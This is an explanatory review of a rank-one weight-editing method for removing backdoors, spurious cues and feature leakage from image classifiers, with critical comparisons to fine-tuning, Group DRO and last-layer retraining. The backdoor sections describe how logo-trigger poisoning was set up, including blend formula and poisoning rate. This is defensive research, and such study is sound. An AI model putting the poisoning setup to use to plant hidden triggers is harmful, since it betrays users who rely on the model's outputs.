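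The total change can span several layers and have a rank above one. Suppose the algorithm edits layer 8, then layer 5, then layer 8 again. The edit to layer 5 changes the keys that reach layer 8, so the second edit to layer 8 will usually have a different direction from the first. The two edits to layer 8 then add up to a rank-two change, while the change to layer 5 is rank one. If the algorithm edits only layer 8, with the same image pair and the same $C$, the direction stays the same and the total change remains rank one.

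Dynamic rectification usually removed more of the fault than static rectification, which edits only the final layer, but it could also change more than one layer. A better choice of layer, more edited layers or a higher rank could each explain the improvement. An experiment that used the score once to select a layer, then edited only that layer, would help to separate these explanations.

### How often the score finds the best layer

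To test the score directly, Yang and colleagues trained 12 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or the skin photographs, using two trigger patterns. They edited each layer of each network separately and ranked the layers by the results. They then measured recall, the percentage of cases in which the best layer was among the one, three or five layers with the highest scores.

| Network | Models tested | Layers per model | Top-1 recall | Top-3 recall | Top-5 recall |
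|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in nine of the 12 networks. Random guessing would find the best layer in about one, so the score does help identify where to edit, despite the problems with its derivation. The individual percentages are very uncertain. Four successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for the true success rate, and the result for EfficientNet-B4 is based on one success and one failure.

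Algorithm 1 uses only the highest-scoring layer, so top-1 recall is the relevant figure for it. Top-3 recall matters to a developer willing to try a few layers and compare the results. Recall also counts all misses equally. Choosing the second-best layer does little harm if it works almost as well as the best, but a miss makes the repair fail if only one layer works.

Trying every layer may be practical for a small network, since eight edits at a little over a minute each would take about ten minutes. But the developer would need enough images with the cue to compare the edited networks reliably, whereas computing the score requires only one image pair and the key statistics. The score's advantage grows with the number of layers and rounds.

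### A warning from language models

A layer can be important to a prediction without being the best place to change it. Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that attribution can find important features. In the image classifier Inception, disabling an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance was enough to change the prediction. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that in language models this kind of information hardly helps to choose a layer for editing.

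Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned, such as the country in which a city lies. They located each fact by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They also used the rank-one method of Meng and colleagues to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time.

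At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Over all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably came from that one layer. But the tracing effect was no more useful when success was measured by how well an edit carried over to paraphrases or left similar subjects unchanged.

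Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information the model has gathered in several others. This could also happen in an image classifier, since a later layer can remove a trigger signal that earlier layers passed on.

Yang and colleagues do not use the localisation methods for language models because these trace individual tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, and an image classifier has none. A developer could trace image locations instead, by copying activations from the cleansed image into the corrupted one only where the logo is and seeing at which layer this restores the correct prediction. This would test a layer's role directly, but not whether the layer is suitable for editing.

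The negative result may not apply directly to rectification, because Hase and colleagues mostly inserted false facts, whereas rectification restores a response the network already has. Their closest equivalent was Fact Forcing, a task in which they edited the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing and editing were most strongly related in this task, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. Yang and colleagues' score also includes the edit direction, which causal tracing ignores, and in their own test it usually identified the best layer.

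The need for a stronger comparison than random guessing does carry over to image classifiers. Even in Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The equivalent here would be to find the layer that works best on average for a given architecture and type of fault, then edit that layer in new networks. The recall test does not include this comparison, so it does not show whether calculating a score for each network is better than using one well-chosen layer for all of them.

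## How well does it remove triggers, spurious cues and leaked features?

Yang and colleagues tested rectification on backdoors, spurious cues and feature leakage, using both the static version, which edits only the final layer, and the dynamic one.

They also repaired the same networks with other methods for comparison. They fine-tuned only the last convolutional layer. Patching switches off neurons associated with a backdoor. P-ClArC and A-ClArC add a module to the network to counteract the cue, and A-ClArC also retrains some of the layers. In the tables below, $n$ is the number of cleansed images that a repair used, and "unedited" means the faulty network before any repair. Yang and colleagues label it the "benign model" in several of their tables, even though it has the fault.

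### Backdoors

For the main backdoor test, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a Firefox logo as the trigger and the first class as the attacker's target. Under the logo, each pixel of a poisoned image is a mixture,

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi\,\tau + (1-\varphi)\,x,$$

where $\tau$ is the logo's pixel, $x$ is the original pixel and $\varphi$ is the logo's visibility, set to 0.5. The poisoned share of ImageNet, 0.1%, sounds tiny, but ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so 0.1% of them is about as many as a whole class. The network saw roughly as many logos labelled "tench" as real tench.

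| Repair | CIFAR-10 attack success (%) | CIFAR-10 overall accuracy (%) | ImageNet attack success (%) | ImageNet overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.94 | 93.67 | 87.24 | 69.05 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 1 | 73.07 | 90.83 | 79.91 | 65.95 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 10 | 30.14 | 91.57 | 33.73 | 68.66 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 20 | 13.22 | 91.58 | 21.86 | 68.42 |
| Patching, n = 20 | 12.19 | 89.70 | 13.81 | 65.59 |
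| P-ClArC, n = 20 | 6.21 | 89.97 | 8.09 | 65.42 |
| A-ClArC, n = 20 | 6.32 | 92.53 | 8.73 | 67.17 |
| Static edit, n = 1 | 2.57 | 92.93 | 3.01 | 67.87 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 1 | 1.34 | 93.65 | 1.61 | 66.77 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 20 | 0.26 | 93.61 | 0.12 | 68.84 |

Dynamic rectification removed nearly all of the backdoor with a single pair of images, reducing the attack success rate from 99.94% to 1.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.24% to 1.61% on ImageNet. With twenty pairs, both rates were close to zero. Fine-tuning on twenty images left rates of 13.22% on CIFAR-10 and 21.86% on ImageNet.

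The CIFAR-10 rates are about as low as they could be, because even a network without a backdoor assigns some images to the first class by mistake. If it gets 6% of images wrong and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it puts about 0.7% of images from other classes in the first class. The one-pair edit came close to this level. The twenty-pair edit went below it, which may mean that the edited network had become slightly biased against the attacker's class.

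But a low attack success rate does not guarantee correct answers. If an edited network classified the agama with the logo as a frog instead of a tench, the attack would count as a failure, but the answer would still be wrong. Yang and colleagues show examples of the edit restoring the correct class, but they do not report accuracy on all the images with the trigger, so it is unclear how often it does so.

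With dynamic rectification, the one-pair edit also lowered overall ImageNet accuracy from 69.05% to 66.77%, or about 1,140 fewer correct predictions on the 50,000 test images. With twenty pairs, the loss was about 105 images. The additional pairs therefore did more to limit side effects than to counter the trigger, because one pair had already removed most of the trigger's effect.

Dynamic rectification consistently lowers the attack success rate more than editing the final layer does, but Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently outperforms that edit does not hold for accuracy. On ImageNet, the one-pair static edit was 1.1 percentage points more accurate overall, and its attack success rate was only 1.4 points higher. A developer who expects the trigger to be rare might prefer the static edit, because a loss of accuracy affects ordinary images too.

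They repeated the test with a Phoenix logo as the trigger.

| Repair (Phoenix logo) | CIFAR-10 attack success (%) | CIFAR-10 overall accuracy (%) | ImageNet attack success (%) | ImageNet overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.79 | 94.01 | 78.24 | 68.95 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 1 | 69.07 | 91.59 | 77.45 | 65.45 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 20 | 9.70 | 92.85 | 20.23 | 68.63 |
| Static edit, n = 1 | 4.49 | 93.32 | 15.24 | 66.06 |
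| Dynamic edit, n = 1 | 0.65 | 93.37 | 6.15 | 66.74 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 20 | 0.16 | 93.55 | 1.73 | 68.86 |

The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but the Phoenix logo was harder to remove from the ImageNet network. Editing with one pair left an attack success rate of 6.15% with dynamic rectification and 15.24% with static rectification. This time the dynamic edit was better on both measures. Two logos are too few to show how much the result of a one-pair edit varies between triggers, but a developer can't count on an attack success rate of 1% or 2%.

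All of these backdoors come from the blend attack. Yang and colleagues chose it because a visible logo strongly biases the prediction. They argue that success against such a strong attack suggests the method would also work against newer ones, which make much smaller changes to the image.

This argument is weak, because an attack that is strong in their sense may still be easy to remove with an edit. A rank-one edit responds to one input direction, so it works best if the trigger produces similar keys in every image. A fixed logo is close to the ideal case. Other attacks warp the whole image very slightly or give each image its own invisible pattern, and their keys may differ a lot from image to image. The two logos also provide a small counterexample. On ImageNet, the Phoenix logo was the weaker trigger before the edit (78.24% against 87.24%) but the stronger one afterwards.

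### Changing the trigger's position and visibility

An attacker may vary the trigger's form, so Yang and colleagues trained one network on logos at four levels of visibility and another on logos in five positions. They edited each network with a single pair, in which the logo was at 0.5 visibility for the first network and in the bottom right corner for the second, and then tested the networks on the other versions. They do not name the dataset, but the accuracies suggest CIFAR-10.

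| Trigger in the test images | Attack success, unedited (%) | After patching (%) | After dynamic edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility 0.5 (used for the edit) | 95.29 | 26.86 | 5.17 |
| Visibility 0.3 | 95.15 | 30.84 | 6.84 |
| Visibility 0.7 | 97.81 | 32.42 | 7.65 |
| Visibility 1.0 | 99.21 | 37.19 | 7.91 |
| Bottom right (used for the edit) | 99.74 | 29.31 | 6.36 |
| Top left | 99.57 | 34.42 | 9.24 |
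| Centre | 99.76 | 34.58 | 9.47 |
| Bottom left | 99.90 | 34.88 | 8.95 |

The edit worked almost as well on the other versions as on the one in the exemplar pair. It lowered overall accuracy from 92.85% to 91.21% in the visibility test and from 91.23% to 90.85% in the position test. Patching lowered accuracy more, to 89.61% in the visibility test and 89.22% in the position test.

Both results fit the algebra of the edit. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a logo in the top left corner should produce much the same keys as one in the bottom right. Visibility is a little less obvious. Suppose that a logo with visibility $\varphi$ adds $\varphi t$ to a clean key $k$, and that the edit direction is orthogonal to clean keys. An edit made at visibility 0.5 subtracts $0.5\,Wt$ from the output for its own key. For a logo of any other visibility, the scaling factor is $s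 = \varphi/0.5$, so the edit subtracts

$$\frac{\varphi}{0.5} \times 0.5\,Wt = \varphi\,Wt,$$

which is exactly what that logo added. In a real network the earlier layers are non-linear, so this holds only approximately.

The networks had trained on every version in the table, so the tests do not show how well the edits would work on a version new to the network, such as a rotated logo. The edits also left more of the backdoor than in the main test, even for the version in the exemplar pair (5.17% and 6.36%, compared with 1.34%). A backdoor that responds to several versions of a trigger may be harder to remove with one pair, although the comparison is between different networks.

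### Logos as spurious cues

To create a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues used the same logos but left the labels correct. They added a logo to 50% of the first class's training images in CIFAR-10 and 60% in ImageNet, and to no images of other classes. They then compared the network's accuracy on first-class test images with and without the logo. These are the results for the Firefox logo.

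| Repair | CIFAR-10 gap (points) | Without logo (%) | With logo (%) | Overall (%) | ImageNet gap (points) | Without logo (%) | With logo (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.58 | 94.42 | 100.00 | 94.00 | 10.41 | 81.25 | 91.66 | 69.04 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 10 | 11.44 | 88.22 | 99.66 | 93.32 | 10.41 | 64.58 | 74.99 | 68.01 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 20 | 10.65 | 88.97 | 99.62 | 93.47 | 10.41 | 64.58 | 74.99 | 68.18 |
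| P-ClArC, n = 20 | 0.23 | 16.89 | 17.12 | 88.29 | 2.59 | 8.32 | 10.91 | 66.84 |
| A-ClArC, n = 20 | 2.57 | 76.77 | 79.34 | 92.41 | 6.59 | 75.66 | 82.25 | 67.01 |
| Static edit, n = 1 | 2.23 | 96.65 | 98.88 | 93.19 | 6.25 | 81.25 | 87.50 | 67.64 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 1 | 1.86 | 94.29 | 96.15 | 92.93 | 4.17 | 81.66 | 85.83 | 67.50 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 20 | 0.12 | 94.30 | 94.42 | 93.99 | 2.08 | 81.25 | 83.33 | 68.94 |

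The best result came from the dynamic edit with twenty pairs on CIFAR-10. It reduced the gap from 5.58 points to 0.12 and hardly changed the accuracy on images without the logo. P-ClArC achieved a gap almost as small, but only because the network misclassified more than 80% of the first class with or without the logo. Fine-tuning made the CIFAR-10 gap larger because the network still recognised nearly every image with the logo but got worse at recognising images without it.

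The ImageNet results are much less certain because the test sets are small. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, and most of the accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/48, so each set probably contained 48 images. If so, the original gap of 10.41 points is a difference of five images (44 correct with the logo and 39 without), and the final gap of 2.08 points is a difference of one. With so few images available, the two sets are probably the same pictures with and without the logo. This would make the comparison fairer, but each image would still change an accuracy by about 2 points.

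A smaller gap can also come partly from an unwanted change. The static edit on CIFAR-10 reduced the gap by 3.35 points, but only 1.12 points came from lower accuracy on images with the logo, and the other 2.23 came from higher accuracy on images without it. Overall accuracy fell from 94.00% to 93.19%. If the clean set contained all the test images of the first class, the other nine classes lost about 1.1 points on average. The edit seems to have weakened the effect of the logo but also made the network choose the first class more often in general.

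The Phoenix logo gives a clearer example.

| Repair (Phoenix logo) | CIFAR-10 gap (points) | Without logo (%) | With logo (%) | Overall (%) | ImageNet gap (points) | Without logo (%) | With logo (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.48 | 94.67 | 97.15 | 94.14 | 18.75 | 77.08 | 95.83 | 69.14 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 10 | 7.13 | 86.80 | 93.93 | 93.67 | 23.25 | 65.99 | 89.24 | 67.41 |
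| Fine-tuning, n = 20 | 6.61 | 86.67 | 93.28 | 94.07 | 17.40 | 68.32 | 85.72 | 67.83 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 1 | 1.50 | 93.28 | 94.78 | 94.03 | – | – | – | – |
| Dynamic edit, n = 20 | 0.74 | 97.15 | 97.89 | 94.04 | 2.83 | 81.25 | 84.08 | 67.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the dynamic edit with twenty pairs reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without the logo from 2.48 points to 0.74, but only because accuracy on images without the logo rose to 97.15%. Accuracy on images with the logo also rose, from 97.15% to 97.89%. Rectification should have the opposite effect, because it is meant to make the network respond to an image with the logo as it does to one without. The one-pair edit left a larger gap but changed accuracy on images with the logo in the right direction.

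The table omits the one-pair ImageNet result because the published figures contradict each other. Yang and colleagues report 93.35% accuracy without the logo and 86.42% with it, but say that the logo *increased* accuracy by 6.93 points.

The gap doesn't measure how the logo affects images of other classes, which is probably more serious. A network that has seen the logo only on pictures of the first class may assign a truck or a cat to that class when the logo is present. Yang and colleagues could have measured this by pasting the logo onto test images of the other classes, as they did in the backdoor tests, but they report accuracy only for images of the first class. On CIFAR-10, this choice also limits the measured effect to 5.58 points, because the network already recognised 94.42% of those images without the logo.

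### Skin photographs

The skin photographs are a better test of practical use because nobody added the coloured patches to create a fault. Yang and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks to distinguish benign from malignant lesions, then compared accuracy on benign lesions with and without patches. Both edits used ten pairs.

| Repair | Gap (points) | Benign without patch (%) | Benign with patch (%) | Overall (%) |
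|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.00 | 61.50 | 87.50 | 79.00 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 10 | 21.00 | 62.00 | 83.00 | 79.50 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 20 | 11.50 | 53.00 | 64.50 | 80.50 |
| A-ClArC, n = 20 | 5.00 | 54.50 | 59.50 | 79.50 |
| Static edit, n = 10 | 4.50 | 60.00 | 64.50 | 79.50 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 10 | 1.50 | 61.00 | 62.50 | 80.00 |

The dynamic edit reduced the gap from 26 points to 1.5 and lowered accuracy on images without patches by half a point. Fine-tuning with twenty images left a gap of 11.5 points and lowered that accuracy by 8.5 points.

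All the accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests sets of 200 images. If the two sets were independent samples of this size, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18 to 34 points for the original gap and about −8 to 11 points for the final gap. The large reduction is therefore hard to explain by chance, but the choice of test images could easily account for the three-point difference between the static and dynamic edits.

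The results of Rieger and colleagues suggest that the patched lesions are easier to classify even for a network that never learned the shortcut. If the photographs with and without patches show different lesions, an edit that removes the whole gap between them could overcorrect.

The edit removed the help that patches had given the network, but did not make it any better at recognising benign lesions. Accuracy on benign lesions with patches fell by 25 points, so the network would now classify a further 50 out of 200 as malignant. A clinic would accept these false alarms if the edit also stopped the network from classifying melanomas as benign because of a patch. Yang and colleagues did not test this, though they could have done so by pasting patches next to malignant lesions.

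### Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the spurious cue is the background, which can cover most of the image. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on this dataset and repaired it with ten cleansed images.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.90 | 87.70 |
| Group DRO | 63.60 | 87.60 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 10 | 63.12 | 86.50 |
| Static edit, n = 10 | 66.84 | 87.64 |
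| Dynamic edit, n = 10 | 69.18 | 87.68 |

The dynamic edit raised worst-group accuracy by 6.28 points with almost no loss in overall accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.9 points for a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on the same dataset. Given that variation, the gain over the unedited network is probably real, but the 2.34-point difference between the dynamic and static edits could be due to chance.

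The network still misclassified nearly a third of its worst group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suggest what a complete repair might achieve. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way and tested it on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without any change to the network.

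If the ResNet-34 would also have reached about 94% without the backgrounds, the dynamic edit closed only about a fifth of the gap. This is probably because forests and lakes vary far more than a logo, so their keys point in many directions, and a rank-one edit acts on only one of them.

The comparison with Group DRO is misleading. Group DRO is a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all images:

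$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the images in group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. The method requires a group label for every training image, so we would expect it to do much better than an edit that uses ten pairs.

Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced this way of training large networks, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% with their fully tuned version. Kirichenko and colleagues compare against the same figure. Yang and colleagues report 63.60%, barely above the unedited network.

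Poor tuning could explain part of the difference. A large network can fit its training images perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves little for Group DRO to improve in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A strong penalty on large weights gave 84.6%, and stopping training early gave 86.0%. Even with the usual weak penalty and training to the end, they reached 76.9%, still above the dynamic edit's 69.18%.

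Yang and colleagues used a smaller network and do not give their Group DRO settings. Sagawa and colleagues also started from a network already trained on other images. These differences prevent an exact comparison, but the 63.60% result is not evidence that a rank-one edit can outperform a properly trained Group DRO network.

The overall accuracies in the two papers are not comparable either. The Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which is mostly the easy combinations (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water), so a standard network can average 97.3%. A plain average over the test images would be lower and might explain the 87.70% in the table.

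### Feature leakage

Yang and colleagues tested for feature leakage on BlockMNIST, in which each image contains a digit and an uninformative null block. They measured leakage with a score from their earlier work on non-robust features, where a lower score is better. One of the methods compared, IG regularisation, trains a network to keep its attributions stable.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Leakage score |
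|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.17 | 3.597 |
| IG regularisation | 94.14 | 3.417 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 20 | 98.67 | 2.929 |
| Static edit, n = 1 | 98.97 | 2.655 |
| Dynamic edit, n = 1 | 99.03 | 2.417 |

The dynamic edit lowered the leakage score by 33% and accuracy by only 0.14 points. Fine-tuning lowered the score by 19%, and IG regularisation by 5%. If the scale starts at zero, most of the leakage remained after the edit. A network trained on images with the digit always on top would be a useful reference, since Shah and colleagues found that such a network does not leak. Without its score, it is hard to judge how close 2.417 is to the lowest score an ordinary network could reach.

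This is also the experiment that matters least in practice. The networks of Shah and colleagues hardly used the null block for their predictions, so a lower score may help someone reading attribution maps without making the network's decisions more reliable.

### Repeating the experiments

Yang and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without error bars or the number of runs. Some figures look like averages, such as the accuracies for the one-pair dynamic edit on ImageNet, which correspond to 39.2 and 41.2 correct images out of 48 and would fit an average over five runs. A developer cannot tell from an average alone how bad an unlucky run can be. Brown and colleagues found that the result of a rank-one edit varied considerably with the random starting point of the search. With a single pair, the result may also depend on which image the developer chooses.

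It is also unclear how much the method depends on the quality of the cleansed image. In the logo experiments, Yang and colleagues had the exact original of every corrupted image because they had added the logos themselves. In practice, a developer would usually have to remove the mark from a suspicious image by hand or with software. The skin photographs required this kind of manual work, and Yang and colleagues report results for only ten pairs of them. Their claim that a single cleansed sample can be enough therefore rests on experiments with artificial cues and perfect cleansed copies.

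Yang's website has a code entry next to the paper, but no public repository seems to exist yet. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments.

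## What are the trade-offs against fine-tuning on cleansed images?

Fine-tuning and editing can both start from a few cleansed images, but they aim at different targets and move the weights in different directions.

Fine-tuning minimises a loss on labels. For an image with label $y$, the usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c - 1$ for the labelled class and $p_c$ for every other class. Backpropagation turns these numbers into a gradient $g_{ij}$ for the layer's output from each location. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the layer's weights by

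$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{(i,j)} g_{ij}\,k_{ij}^\top.$$

Each term in the sum is an outer product, so a training step with only one location would also have rank one. An edit, $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$, differs from such a step in both vectors. It uses $C^{-1}k^*$ where fine-tuning uses the raw key, and in the two-dimensional example, using the raw key applied half of the correction to clean images. Fine-tuning also sums terms over every location, image and step, so the total change soon acts on many directions.

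The other vector sets the new output. In an edit, it moves the layer's output towards the activations the layer already produces for the cleansed image. In fine-tuning, any change that raises $p_y$ lowers the loss, including a general preference for class $y$ or a response to one particular photograph. Fine-tuning on a label has an advantage when the network misclassifies the cleansed image, because it can correct the mistake, while an edit would copy it.

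A cleansed image contains little information about the fault. Suppose a network has a backdoor triggered by a logo, and it gives a plain photograph of an agama a 99% probability of being an agama. The loss's derivative with respect to the agama score is only −0.01, and the logo plays no part in it. If the logo is present and the probability is 1%, the derivative is −0.99. Training on the corrupted image with its correct label therefore targets the trigger directly, while training on the cleansed image alone relies on the network forgetting the trigger as its weights change.

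### What "one cleansed image" leaves out

Yang and colleagues emphasise that their method can work with a single cleansed image. That image defines the edit, but the whole procedure needs more images.

| Requirement | Rank-one edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Images that define the repair | At least one matched pair | Any suitable images, matched or not |
| Labels for those images | None | One per image |
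| Ordinary images for $C$ | A large, varied sample without labels | None |
| Images to check accuracy | Labelled | Labelled |
| Images to choose settings | Some with the cue, some without | Some with the cue, some without |
| Settings | Layer, step size, number of steps | Layers, step size, number of steps |

Collecting and processing the images for $C$ usually takes little work because they need no labels and the network only has to process them once. The linear algebra is manageable too. Brown and colleagues give a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix as an example of how large $C$ can get, which takes about 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. They also note that a developer can avoid inverting $C$ by solving a least-squares problem for $C^{-1}k^*$.

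Checking the accuracy budget is more demanding. Suppose an edit makes 4% of a network's predictions newly wrong and 1% newly right, a net loss of 3 points. With 100 labelled images, the standard error of the measured loss is about 2.2 points, so the developer could not reliably enforce a 3-point limit. With 1,000 images, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. The developer can also count how many predictions changed, which requires no labels. If the edit changes 2% of predictions on ordinary images, it cannot have lowered accuracy on them by more than 2 points. Both checks work equally well for fine-tuning.

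Choosing the settings also requires data. Yang and colleagues used an editing step size of $10^{-4}$ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and $10^{-5}$ for the skin photographs, but do not explain how they chose these values. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, workable step sizes ranged from $10^{-5}$ for some fine-tuning of later layers to 100 for some low-rank edits. They searched a grid of values for each method and used validation images from the editing task to choose between the results. With Yang and colleagues' attribution score, one can choose the layer without such images, but not the step size.

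Making the matched pair may require manual work, as it did for the skin photographs, whereas fine-tuning could have used photographs of other lesions that never had a patch. Yang and colleagues argue that their method needs only a coarse detection of the unwanted feature because it edits at the level of the whole image. But the developer still has to produce a cleansed copy, and the researchers did not test how rough that copy can be.

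An edit also needs at least one image that contains the cue. This matters most for backdoors, since the owner of a network may suspect a trigger without having seen it. Ordinary fine-tuning needs only clean, labelled images, so the owner can try it against an unknown trigger.

### The fine-tuning baseline

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last convolutional layer, on at most 20 images. They fixed the step size at $10^{-3}$ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and $10^{-5}$ for the skin photographs, and used the same accuracy limits as for editing.

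This comparison is reasonable when data are extremely scarce. Static rectification and fine-tuning both change only the final layer, so they differ mainly in their target and in the rank restriction. In a standard ResNet-18, the last convolution has 2,359,296 weights, and fine-tuning can adjust all of them independently. Once the direction is fixed, a rank-one edit of the same layer leaves only 512 numbers to choose (one per output channel) if each key is a whole patch of input, or 4,608 (nine per output channel) if each key is a single location. It is therefore unsurprising that the edit generalised much better from one image.

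The comparison is weaker evidence of how well fine-tuning can work. Twenty images are 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while researchers studying backdoor defences usually allow 5%, or 2,500 images. Yang and colleagues do not report trying other step sizes. The one they used was 100 times the lowest that Brown and colleagues found effective for later layers, though in different networks. Dynamic rectification could also choose among all the layers, while the baseline could not adjust the classification layer.

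Yang and colleagues count cleansed samples for both the edit and fine-tuning but do not say whether fine-tuning also used the corrupted copies with their correct labels. If it did not, the edit used information about the cue that fine-tuning lacked.

In the spurious-cue test on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 20 images lowered accuracy on clean images of the affected class by more than 5 points. Training on cleansed images of that class should have raised it, which suggests a problem with the training itself. The step size may have been too large, or the batch normalisation layers may have changed. These layers keep running averages of their inputs, which Brown and colleagues froze because a small repair set could pull them away from the original training data. Yang and colleagues say they kept the other layers' parameters fixed, but the running averages are not trained parameters and may have changed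 anyway.

A better test would give both methods the same images, including those used for validation, and tune both with equal care. It would also increase the number of images until fine-tuning matched the rank-one edit. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still falling quickly between 10 and 20 images, so the experiment used too few images to show how many fine-tuning needs.

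### Retraining only the classification layer

For spurious cues, a stronger baseline already existed. Deep Feature Reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps every convolutional layer fixed and trains a new classification layer on a balanced set, in which the cue no longer predicts the label. With two classes, $y_n = \pm 1$, and a vector of final features $h_n$ for each image, it amounts to logistic regression:

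$$\min_{w,b} \sum_n \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_n(w^\top h_n + b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$ sets many of the weights to zero, which is useful because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and the balanced Waterbirds set had only about 500 images. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the regression on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

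Training a new classification layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, or to 87.7% without the penalty. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method worked because the network had already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class score for a full Waterbirds image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A new classification layer can therefore reduce the background's contribution to the score without the network having to relearn how to recognise the bird.

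They also tried retraining more of the network from scratch on the balanced images.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds worst group (%) | CelebA worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Classification layer and last convolution | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Classification layer and last residual block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |

Retraining the last convolution on a few hundred images does little harm, but it brings no benefit over retraining the classification layer alone. Retraining the whole network was far worse because so few images cannot replace the original training set. Fine-tuning the whole network from ImageNet weights, rather than training it from scratch, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds.

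The improvement comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The background helps to classify typical pictures, so a network that relies on it less loses some accuracy on them.

The balanced set can be smaller if the developer reuses the training data. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so a balanced subset has 224. Retraining on such subsets reached 90.2%, although choosing the settings still required validation images with group labels. By comparison, the dynamic edit reached 69.18% with ten cleansed images.

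The method may not explain all of this difference of more than 20 points, because last-layer retraining depends heavily on the quality of the features. Kirichenko and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Without that pretraining, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-34 and do not say whether they pretrained it.

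Retraining the classification layer also cannot supply features that the network has not learned well. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. When an image's texture and shape suggested different classes, a standard ResNet-50 chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%, or to 74.5% when the training data included ordinary pictures. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, write that useful information can disappear before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several datasets by retraining a classifier on selected features from all the layers.

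### Separating the cue from the object

Global average pooling also limits the final features of many convolutional networks, because it averages each channel over all locations. If a channel responds to the bird in one place and to the forest in another, its average mixes the two, and the classification layer cannot use one without the other.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replace this average with a weighted one. For channel $j$, with activations $A_j(r,s)$ at row $r$ and column $s$,

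$$h_j = \sum_{r,s} a_j(r,s)\,A_j(r,s).$$

In ordinary pooling, every weight $a_j(r,s)$ is one divided by the number of locations. In their method, a small attention module calculates the weights separately for each image. They train this module together with a new classification layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

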